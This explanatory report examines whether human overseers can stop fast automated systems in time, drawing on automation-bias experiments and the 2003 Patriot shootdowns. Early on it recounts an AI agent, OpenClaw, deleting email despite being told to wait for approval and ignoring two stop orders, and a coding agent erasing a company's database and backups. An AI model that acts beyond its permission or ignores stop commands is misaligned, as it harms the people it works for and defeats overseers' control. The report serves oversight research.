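# Measuring Whether Human Overseers Can Keep Pace with Fast AI Decisions

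## What it takes to stop a fast machine, and how it can be measured

Human oversight of an automated system means a person watches what the system does and can step in when something goes wrong. Airlines, armies, stock exchanges and software companies use it as a safeguard, and for many systems it is the main one. It works only if the person can act in time to help. Many machines now act within seconds, and others send one reviewer hundreds of requests a day.

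A small case from February 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had set OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself), to work on her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to take no action until she agreed. It began deleting messages anyway. She sent two differently worded orders to stop, and neither worked. Yue wrote, in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer, where she killed its processes by hand. She lost more email with every second of the run. She told followers that the same set-up had worked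 for weeks on a test inbox, in remarks quoted in Goldman (2026), *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. The real inbox was much larger. It probably filled the agent's working memory, causing the software to compress the earlier conversation and drop her instruction.

Yue had asked for a person *in the loop*, where the machine waits for approval before it acts. She got a person *on the loop*, where the machine acts unless somebody stops it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the record of a 2025 research seminar, makes the same distinction between approving an output and monitoring with the power to intervene. A slow reviewer in the loop holds up the work, which creates pressure to approve faster, whereas on the loop the machine keeps working and any harm continues until someone intervenes.

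### The parts of an intervention

Nuclear regulators had to think about human speed long before AI agents existed, because they need to know whether a control-room crew will act in time after a pump fails. IDHEAS-ECA, the 2022 method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for estimating crew failures, divides an operator's task into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, plus coordination between teams when more than one takes part. Stopping a machine adds one more stage, the delay before the action takes effect.

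So an intervention has five stages: noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and taking effect. Yue noticed and understood the deletions while there was still email to save, and she decided quickly. She lost time at the last two stages, because the orders she could give from her phone had no effect and the method that worked was somewhere else. Better warnings or clearer explanations from the agent would have saved her very little time.

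*Time required* is how long a person takes to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the delay before the act takes effect. *Time available* is the interval between the first sign that something is wrong and the last moment when stopping it still helps. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) refers to a "critical window" before an output takes effect.

That window can be zero. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that in April 2026 an agent erased a company's live data and its backups in nine seconds. The hosting provider's interface let a single command delete both without confirmation. If the deletion itself was the first visible sign of trouble, even a faster reviewer would have had no time to stop it, and only a pause before the command could have provided that time.

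### Why one number for each is not enough

A safety document might state that an operator has twelve seconds to respond and needs nine. Both figures vary, because the fault may develop quickly or slowly and the operator may be fresh, new to the job or on the phone. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that single estimates can hide the risk from this variation. Analysts usually estimate the time required from walkthroughs, recorded training exercises and interviews with experienced operators, then reduce it to a mean, a maximum or a 95th percentile. Jefferson and colleagues instead start with the distribution of a large set of completion times from simulated accidents and adjust it for the conditions of the case.

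The quantity of interest is then a probability. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, put it in words: the probability that the time required exceeds the time available before undesired consequences occur. The NRC method writes this as Pt. It writes Pc for the probability that the person fails for some other reason, such as misreading the situation, even with enough time. The overall probability of failure is

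P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

Suppose the twelve and nine seconds in the example above are averages, and the two times are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of three and four seconds. The average margin is three seconds, but the operator is still too late 27% of the time. If the operator also decides wrongly one time in ten when there is enough time, the chance of a timely, correct stop is 0.73 × 0.90, or about 65%.

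People in a hurry make more mistakes, which complicates the multiplication. The NRC accounts for this by listing time pressure among twenty factors that can raise Pc. It defines time pressure as the urgency people feel, which may not match the time they actually have. Reaction times alone, or accuracy measured with unlimited time, therefore can't show whether people would respond correctly in time.

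### Catching errors, and merely refusing

Whether a reviewer decides rightly takes two numbers to describe. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong or dangerous machine actions that the reviewer stops. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. Organisations more often report a third figure, the *override rate*, which is the share of all the machine's proposals that reviewers reject or change, whether right or wrong. It is easy to collect, since nobody has to establish which proposals were wrong. For the same reason it says little alone, as three invented reviewers show, each with 1,000 proposals to judge:

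| Machine and reviewer | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones rejected | Harmless ones rejected | Override rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, careful reviewer | 30 | 30 | 0 | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Nearly perfect machine, nervous reviewer | 1 | 1 | 29 | 3% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Poor machine, reviewer who rejects at random | 300 | 9 | 21 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The random rejecter lets 291 wrong proposals through and has the same override rate as the careful colleague. In general, if p is the share of proposals that are wrong,

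override rate = p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate.

An organisation that knows only the left-hand side of the equation cannot work out the three unknowns on the right. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the machine may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

The catch rate can mislead as well, because anyone can reach 100% by refusing everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to tell good from bad from the readiness to refuse. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for judging overseers. Its measure of ability is called *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"):

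d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Suppose Anna stops 80% of bad actions and 10% of harmless ones. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. Ben stops 95% of bad actions but also 32% of harmless ones, so his d′ is 1.64 − (−0.47) = 2.11. Ben tells good from bad about as well as Anna does, but he refuses more readily, which may be the right policy where a missed error kills people and a false alarm wastes a minute. The random rejecter in the table has a d′ of exactly zero.

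The *criterion* is the point at which a reviewer switches from approving to refusing. Training and better information may raise d′, while instructions, incentives and screen design can shift the criterion without changing d′. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) calls for evaluating AI aids by the shifts in criterion they cause as well as by overall performance. A single pair of rates gives only one point on a reviewer's curve. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of people who check face-recognition matches, gets several points by asking for a confidence rating from −3 (certainly different people) to 3 (certainly the same person) and calculating d′ at each cut-off.

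Studies define a "hit" differently, so anyone comparing them has to check the definition. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which puts language models in the overseer's role, a hit is an error correctly rejected (a catch), while in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) it is correct advice accepted. Swapping the labels leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of the criterion. *Beyond AI advice* also counts only cases in which the person at first disagreed with the machine, so its rates are not directly comparable with rates over all cases. *Beyond Accuracy* records whether a rejection names the actual fault, which is useful because a generally suspicious overseer will reject some errors by accident.

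A perfect hit rate makes d′ infinite, because z of 100% is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to people guessing which teammates are machines. With this correction, a reviewer who catches 20 errors out of 20 scores 20.5/21, or 97.6%. One who catches five out of five scores only 91.7%, so even a flawless reviewer cannot get a very high d′ on a short test.

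### What wears a reviewer down

A reviewer's catch rate varies with how much the reviewer relies on the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss what it failed to flag, because of that reliance. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that this bias is most likely with reliable systems, where it is often rational to pay attention to something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, the inattention becomes a habit, which psychologists call learned carelessness.

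*Approval fatigue* is the decline in a person's attention as they answer one request after another. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described something similar. They said that under time pressure they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the agent had produced its output, and some did not notice at the time that they were checking less. These self-reports do not show how quickly attention falls from the first request to the hundredth.

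People who watch a quiet display for a long time also become worse at noticing the event they are waiting for. The NRC attributes this decline in *vigilance* to mental fatigue from long or demanding tasks, and trying harder does not reliably reverse it.

People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they come to expect nothing and stop searching sooner. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten during a test where half the cases are bad may do much worse at work, where one case in a thousand is bad.

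### Four conditions, and the two that a deadline removes

Sterz and colleagues, writing with the European Union's legal requirement of human oversight in mind, give four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk at all. *Causal power* means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects, which in practice requires a working control. *Epistemic access* means that the person knows enough about the situation they are deciding in, including which interventions exist and what they will do. *Self-control* means that the person can choose any available course of action and follow through on it. *Fitting intentions* are those that suit the role, so a reviewer whose main aim is to clear the queue may lack them.

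In their analysis, time pressure weakens epistemic access and causal power but not self-control. A few seconds may be too short to find out what is happening, and an override available for only a split second may expire before anyone can press the button. Their example of self-control under time pressure is a worker who sees a factory robot about to injure someone and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, though they concede in a footnote that others might call it instinctive. Exhaustion and automation bias weaken both epistemic access and self-control, and can leave overseers with intentions that no longer fit the job. The same reviewer can therefore fail with a machine that acts in two seconds and with one that needs two hundred reviews a day, but for different reasons, and measuring response time will reveal only the first problem.

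Yue intended to protect her inbox and had full self-control. Her typed orders were what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, controls that only seem to influence the system. She may instead have lacked knowledge, since readers told her afterwards that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the plain message "stop". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes an overseer's capability (authority, skill and awareness of the situation) from the feasibility of intervening at that moment. A company can train and certify its reviewers and still leave them without a feasible way to intervene.

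### Four kinds of evidence

Timed experiments give the clearest evidence of cause because the experimenter knows which machine actions are wrong, sets the deadline, and can compare groups that differ only in the deadline or the screen. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues also suggest measuring a system's performance with and without its overseers to test whether they improve it. But participants know something is going to happen, and an hour in a laboratory cannot reproduce months of uneventful work. Volunteers may also work at a different pace from professionals.

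*Planted errors* test reviewers in conditions closer to ordinary work. An organisation slips known bad cases into a reviewer's normal stream and counts how many the reviewer stops, which gives a catch rate under real workload. Measuring the false-alarm rate also requires someone to establish which of the ordinary cases were harmless. The planted cases must resemble real failures so that reviewers do not learn to recognise them as plants, and they cover only the kinds of failure the tester thought of. Planting too many also makes errors less rare, which changes the task being measured.

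Activity logs cover every decision and take almost no effort to collect. They record how long a request stayed open, how many requests a person approved in a row, and how often anyone refused. These records can sometimes rule out careful review, as when someone approves a forty-page file in four seconds, but they cannot establish that careful review took place. The users in *Looks Fine to Me* could keep prompting, approving actions and asking for repairs while checking only whether the final result worked, and a log of those sessions would have shown a busy overseer. Logs also don't record which approvals were mistakes.

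Unlike the other three, reconstructed incidents have real stakes and cover the whole chain from first sign to final effect. They reveal obstacles that no test designer thought to include, such as a stop command that works only from another room. But investigators open a file because something failed, and most cases in which a person stopped the machine in time go unreported, so incidents show how oversight can fail but very little about how often it does. Hindsight makes the first sign look more obvious than it was, and the evidence may be thin. The public knows about Yue's inbox only from her own posts and the explanation the agent generated when she asked what had happened, and a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is a poor substitute for a log.

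## Experiments in which people receive wrong machine advice under time pressure

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on whether people watch instruments less closely when a computer is monitoring the same instruments. Many later studies of automation bias follow its basic design, in which experimenters plant machine errors at known points and count how many of these errors participants catch.

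In *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which eighty undergraduates each flew a simplified simulator for a little over an hour. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. They had ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it returned to normal on its own. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press.

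Each session contained 100 events. The aid failed to give a needed prompt on six of them and gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map on another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always right. The students could have caught every error by glancing at the right part of the screen.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Missing an event because the machine did not flag it is an *omission error*. Obeying a wrong instruction is a *commission error*, and students with the aid made an average of 3.92 out of a possible six (65%). Almost a quarter of them obeyed all six wrong instructions, and only one obeyed none. The commission figure has no comparison group because students without the aid had no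 instructions to obey.

The aid still improved overall performance because it was right far more often than it was wrong. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. An evaluator who looked only at total accuracy would have judged the system a success and missed the collapse in people's ability to correct it.

The students did not think the aid was infallible either. On average they estimated that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66), but they answered that question after the session and may have been rationalising their own behaviour.

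Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students. Half the crews had one person and half had two. The second person shared responsibility for monitoring and also did multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid didn't help, nor did telling students that they must verify. Only training that explained omission and commission errors had an effect. It reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but left omission errors unchanged.

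Professional pilots also made these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios that contained opportunities for both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other indicators of a fire. The pilots wrote afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers make the shutdowns hard to defend as caution, even though ignoring a real fire may be worse than losing an engine for nothing.

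None of these experiments compared a short deadline with a long one. The students were busy and had little time, but they all had the same ten seconds. The results show that people follow wrong advice when the contrary evidence is in front of them, but not whether a shorter deadline makes this worse.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues studied that question in people doing their own job. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) extends their analysis of the experiment, which they first reported in 2024. The participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They looked at images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour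 cells.

Each participant made estimates for 20 images alone, then for the same 20 at least two weeks later with an AI model's predictions on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second countdown, and the interface limited what participants could do after the countdown ended. The predictions, including the wrong ones, came from a real model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

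Rosbach and colleagues defined automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They counted a case as automation bias when the person's unaided estimate was correct, but the AI's prediction and the person's second estimate were both wrong. For example, if a sample contained 20% tumour cells and a pathologist changed their estimate from 18% to 29% after the AI predicted 40%, the case would count as automation bias. Unlike a simple count of agreement with wrong advice, this method excludes errors the person would have made anyway.

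Of 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 (about 7%) were reversals of this kind. In another 29 cases, correct advice fixed a wrong estimate. At the 25% threshold, the advice was therefore associated with slightly more harm than good. It still reduced the average distance from the true value, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The countdown made no difference to how often reversals happened: 19 out of 280 estimates with it, and 19 out of 280 without. It did seem to make them worse. In the untimed reversals the final estimate was 19.4 points from the truth on average, and in the timed ones 27.8. Rosbach and colleagues explain this by heavier reliance on the AI, which they measured with a version of a standard quantity called the *weight of advice*:

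weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

The pathologist who moved from 18% to 29% after the machine advised 40% has a weight of 0.5, because the estimate moved halfway to the machine's. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it entirely. The average weight in the experiment was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

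That increase is too small to explain the severity result by itself. An extra weight of 0.06 would move the final answer by only six points even if the AI's prediction were 100 points away from a person's first estimate, and the gap in severity is more than eight points. Reliance may have risen more in the 19 timed reversals than it did on average. The gap could also be due to chance. With 19 cases on each side and such widely varying errors, its standard error is roughly six points, and Rosbach and colleagues gave only descriptive statistics for it.

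The finding about frequency is no firmer. On a rough calculation, two identical counts of 19 in 280 are compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed an increase from 7% to 10% caused by the deadline. Some of the 38 reversals may also have been unrelated to the AI. A person who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes land on different sides of 25% by chance, and no group repeated the task without advice to show how often that happens.

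Rosbach and colleagues question how well the countdown reproduces the pressure in a pathology laboratory, which comes from the number of specimens waiting. A pathologist there can hurry through easy specimens and spend longer on difficult ones, but a separate timer on every image prevents this.

### Logic puzzles with a timer that people could ignore

The clearest evidence that a deadline can make people accept wrong advice more often comes from a more artificial task. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) recruited people online to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules, which together determined the right answer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

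Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. A third group got no AI, and a fourth got a random mixture. Time pressure came from a session clock and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The timer turned red at zero and counted into negative numbers, but nothing happened to participants who overran.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the timers. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that matched the participant's answer. Among people who saw the recommendation at once, over-reliance was 0.51 without the timers and 0.56 with them, which was not a significant difference. The researchers noticed that people who had already worked with the timers stayed fast without them. Their untimed blocks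 were therefore not typical of untimed work, which might explain why the comparison failed.

They therefore ran a second experiment, with 316 people, in which each person had timers either for the whole 20 minutes or not at all. This time, over-reliance among people who saw the advice at once rose with timers from 0.41 to 0.59, and their average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41. Among those who had to answer first, over-reliance rose less, from 0.36 to 0.44, and they averaged 55 seconds per puzzle.

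Under the deadline, accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 in the group that saw the advice at once, because most of the recommendations they accepted in a hurry were good. Among people without any AI, it fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The deadline made the machine more useful, but it also made the machine's mistakes harder to stop. A manager who cares about accuracy and speed would prefer to show the advice immediately, whereas someone relying on the reviewer to catch the machine's errors would have reason to prefer the slower arrangement.

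Swaroop and colleagues also found that over-reliance was fairly stable. They split participants into a more and a less reliant half, and a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without timers. Personality questionnaires predicted over-reliance poorly. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the more reliant half scored 55% when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. A team can therefore include a few people who catch most errors and others who catch very few, which its average catch rate would not show. A short test may be enough to tell them apart.

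### Varying the time limit directly

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, participants saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

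Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after a two-second view and on 14.8% after a ten-second view. Most of those changes were improvements, since the system was usually right and people's first answers were worse when they had seen the faces only briefly. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell after the advice at every time limit, by 44% of its starting value at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. These differences suggest that wrong advice does more harm under time pressure, but they were not statistically significant, and each person saw only two system errors at each time limit.

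These data also show how much a reported rate of automation bias depends on the denominator. Participants switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. That is 1.4% of all 10,062 trials, or 18% of the 774 trials on which the system was wrong. It is roughly 40% of the wrong-advice trials that participants had first answered correctly, judging by the falls in accuracy. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues report is a share of all aided estimates, so it is comparable to the 1.4% here. The pathologists were not necessarily five times as prone to follow wrong advice as the face matchers, since their AI was wrong much more often. A measure of whether reviewers will stop errors should count only the trials on which the system was wrong.

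PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes another direct comparison, in which 485 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant and half were limited to 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit generally reduced accuracy, and participants still relied heavily on the assistant.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that some of these deadlines created very little pressure. A rough way to check is to look at how much each deadline hurt people's performance without advice. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, where over-reliance rose clearly, the timers lowered unaided accuracy by 15 points. In their first experiment, unaided accuracy did not fall at all. In the study by Hua and colleagues, cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to two lowered participants' accuracy before they saw any advice by about five points.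 The pathologists' unaided estimates got worse by less than two points. Four comparisons on three different tasks are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the idea that people accept more bad advice once a deadline is short enough to make their own work much worse.

A ten-second deadline may be generous for one task and impossible for another, and researchers can at least find out which by timing pilot participants. *Testing a Computational Model of Interruptions*, an experiment on simulated hospital discharges without AI advice, used its pilot participants' average completion time of 1,320 seconds (22 minutes) as the medium deadline and set the other two six minutes shorter and longer.

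Another possibility is that people adjust to a deadline and keep working the same way when they have more time. Rosbach and Hua, like Swaroop in the first experiment, gave every participant both more and less time. This design is efficient when experts are scarce, but it will understate the effect of the deadline if working fast becomes a habit within minutes. The one clear increase came from a comparison of separate groups.

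The stakes matter too, and participants in most of these studies lost nothing by being late and little by being wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tried to raise the stakes while people used AI advice to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. It offered a bonus for correct answers, a deduction for wrong ones, or a bonus for correct answers within a time limit. Pressure improved people's use of the advice under some conditions and worsened it under others. A trial registered for autumn 2026, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, also asks participants how much they would pay for advice that is right two-thirds of the time.

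In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to defer more to wrong advice, although this was a trend and not a firm result. The benefit of extra time seems to depend on how people use it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) made people with high trust in the AI wait ten seconds between seeing its advice and answering, and they relied on it more appropriately and decided more accurately. For people with low trust, a ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the advice appeared had no such benefit.

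### Before or after the advice

Whether people judge a case before they see the advice affects both how they behave and what an experiment can measure. People who have already chosen an answer need time to reconsider it, so a deadline at that stage can keep them from abandoning a correct one. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine providers, cites earlier work in which people accepted AI recommendations more readily when they had more time to decide. Swaroop and colleagues likewise cite an experiment in which less time to revise an answer usually reduced reliance, while less time to look at the problem beforehand had no consistent effect. By contrast, people who see the advice first can finish fastest by accepting it.

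Most reviewers of machine decisions, including programmers who approve an AI agent's commands, see the machine's proposal before forming their own judgment. Experiments that ask people for their own answer first can identify exactly each time someone switches after seeing the advice. But answering first makes people think about the problem, so they may resist bad advice better than a real reviewer would. Rosbach's two-week gap between the two answers largely avoids this problem, but some answers then change by accident rather than because of the advice.

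Early access to a language model may reduce effort even when people have plenty of time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how much time people had and when they could use the model. According to UChicago Computer Science, people with access from the start returned to the source documents less often once they began writing, and they did not necessarily deliberate more when they had enough time.

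### How often the machine errs, and who is checking

Experimenters get very few errors to study if they make the machine as reliable as a good commercial system, as Hua and colleagues found. If a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, fewer than one in five participants would see an error in a session of 200 decisions. Most experiments therefore use machines that are wrong much more often, which may make participants suspicious of them. Some researchers counter this by giving good advice at the start. For example, Swaroop and colleagues made sure the first two recommendations were the best available.

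In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists received advice from a supposed AI that was right on the first ten images and wrong on 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that on images with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The review warns against applying these figures to practice, partly because the product was fictitious.

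Experience helped there but came nowhere near solving the problem. Other studies found effects in the same direction. More experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight in Rosbach's experiment. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray images, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.8 among all participants. However, these studies compared levels of experience without testing whether experts cope better than novices when the deadline shortens. Students and online volunteers are a reasonable first approximation of people in a new job that nobody has yet mastered, but a poor one of trained specialists who recognise most cases at a glance.

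### From one session to a working shift

The longest of these sessions lasted little more than an hour. Swaroop's participants worked for 20 minutes, and Hua's took about 22 minutes on average to judge 78 pairs of faces. Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. At one passenger a minute, an officer would make 480 comparisons in eight hours, perhaps without meeting an impostor all week. Half the pairs in Hua's experiment showed two different people, so it could not measure the lapses that occur when impostors are rare.

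Officers could also improve with repetition, as they learn which kinds of photograph the machine handles badly. They can ask a colleague about a difficult case or hold up the queue for it. A laboratory deadline usually removes these options, so the results might underestimate how well people perform in a well-run workplace. They might still overestimate the performance of an exhausted reviewer at the end of a night shift.

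Longer studies that could settle this are scarce. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 publications, found that few mentioned the loss of skill or the declining ability of people outside the decision process to notice errors, and that none had systematically tracked these problems over time. In Swaroop's first experiment, participants kept up their hurried pace after the timers disappeared, which hints that a busy hour could affect how carefully people check in the quiet hour after it. The experiment tested this only across five-minute blocks.

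## Patriot missile crews and the aircraft they shot down in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles from the ground. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado attack jet on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter on 2 April, killing all three people aboard. The crews worked in conditions that the experiments with students and pathologists did not reproduce. Their shifts were long and mostly uneventful, real targets were rare, and either firing or holding fire could get people killed.

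*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes an email in which Major General Michael Vane, then the commander at Fort Bliss, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email led to the Army Research Laboratory's study of what had gone wrong. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

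A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the software classifies it, partly from its flight path, and puts a symbol on the screen. The operators consider the symbol along with whatever else they know.

In *semi-automatic* mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In *automatic* mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the operator on the loop. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it gives people few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

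Patriot's logic came from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded air, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time for people to work through each step of an engagement. No crew shot down a friendly aircraft in that war, though Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls. He thinks the Army came out of the war overconfident.

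By 2003 Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed the system's performance. The crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radar transmitters. They were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, but both friendly aircraft they shot down appeared on their screens as missiles.

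### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair flying back to their base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. As it began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was likely to fire.

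The crew of a nearby Patriot battery were watching for ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the object using *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a coded radio signal, but received no answer. The object now met every criterion for firing in self-defence, and the crew launched an interceptor. It hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both airmen instantly.

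The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could not try the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and knew less than they might have about nearby aircraft.

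The crews had followed their rules. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, found they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. The British inquiry criticised the rules and the training. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had mostly practised recognising generic threats, with little practice at spotting false alarms. In signal detection terms, this training made crews readier to accept the machine's classification but no better at telling an aircraft from a missile. They needed the missing code and a proper link to headquarters to do that.

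The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A delay might therefore have saved the aircraft even if no one at the console had identified it. The crew could not know that, and if the original classification had been right, they might have been killed while waiting.

It is unclear which of the two modes the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch but does not name the mode. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic operation.

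### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, a setting meant for preparing equipment was now used to approve firing. Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look at each target before firing.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission over central Iraq. According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion command centre, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The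 agreement made everyone "increasingly confident". But the batteries had the same kind of radar and software, so the second report was weaker confirmation than an independent one would have been.

The officer directing the battle at the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the launchers prepared, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. With a missile track on the screen and a launcher ready, the system fired. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation based partly on unnamed Army sources, reported that the operators could have opened a display showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked it.

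The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary itself, in which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". That wording is closer to Hawley's account, in which nobody chose the moment of firing and the officer removed the last barrier while believing that another decision was still to come.

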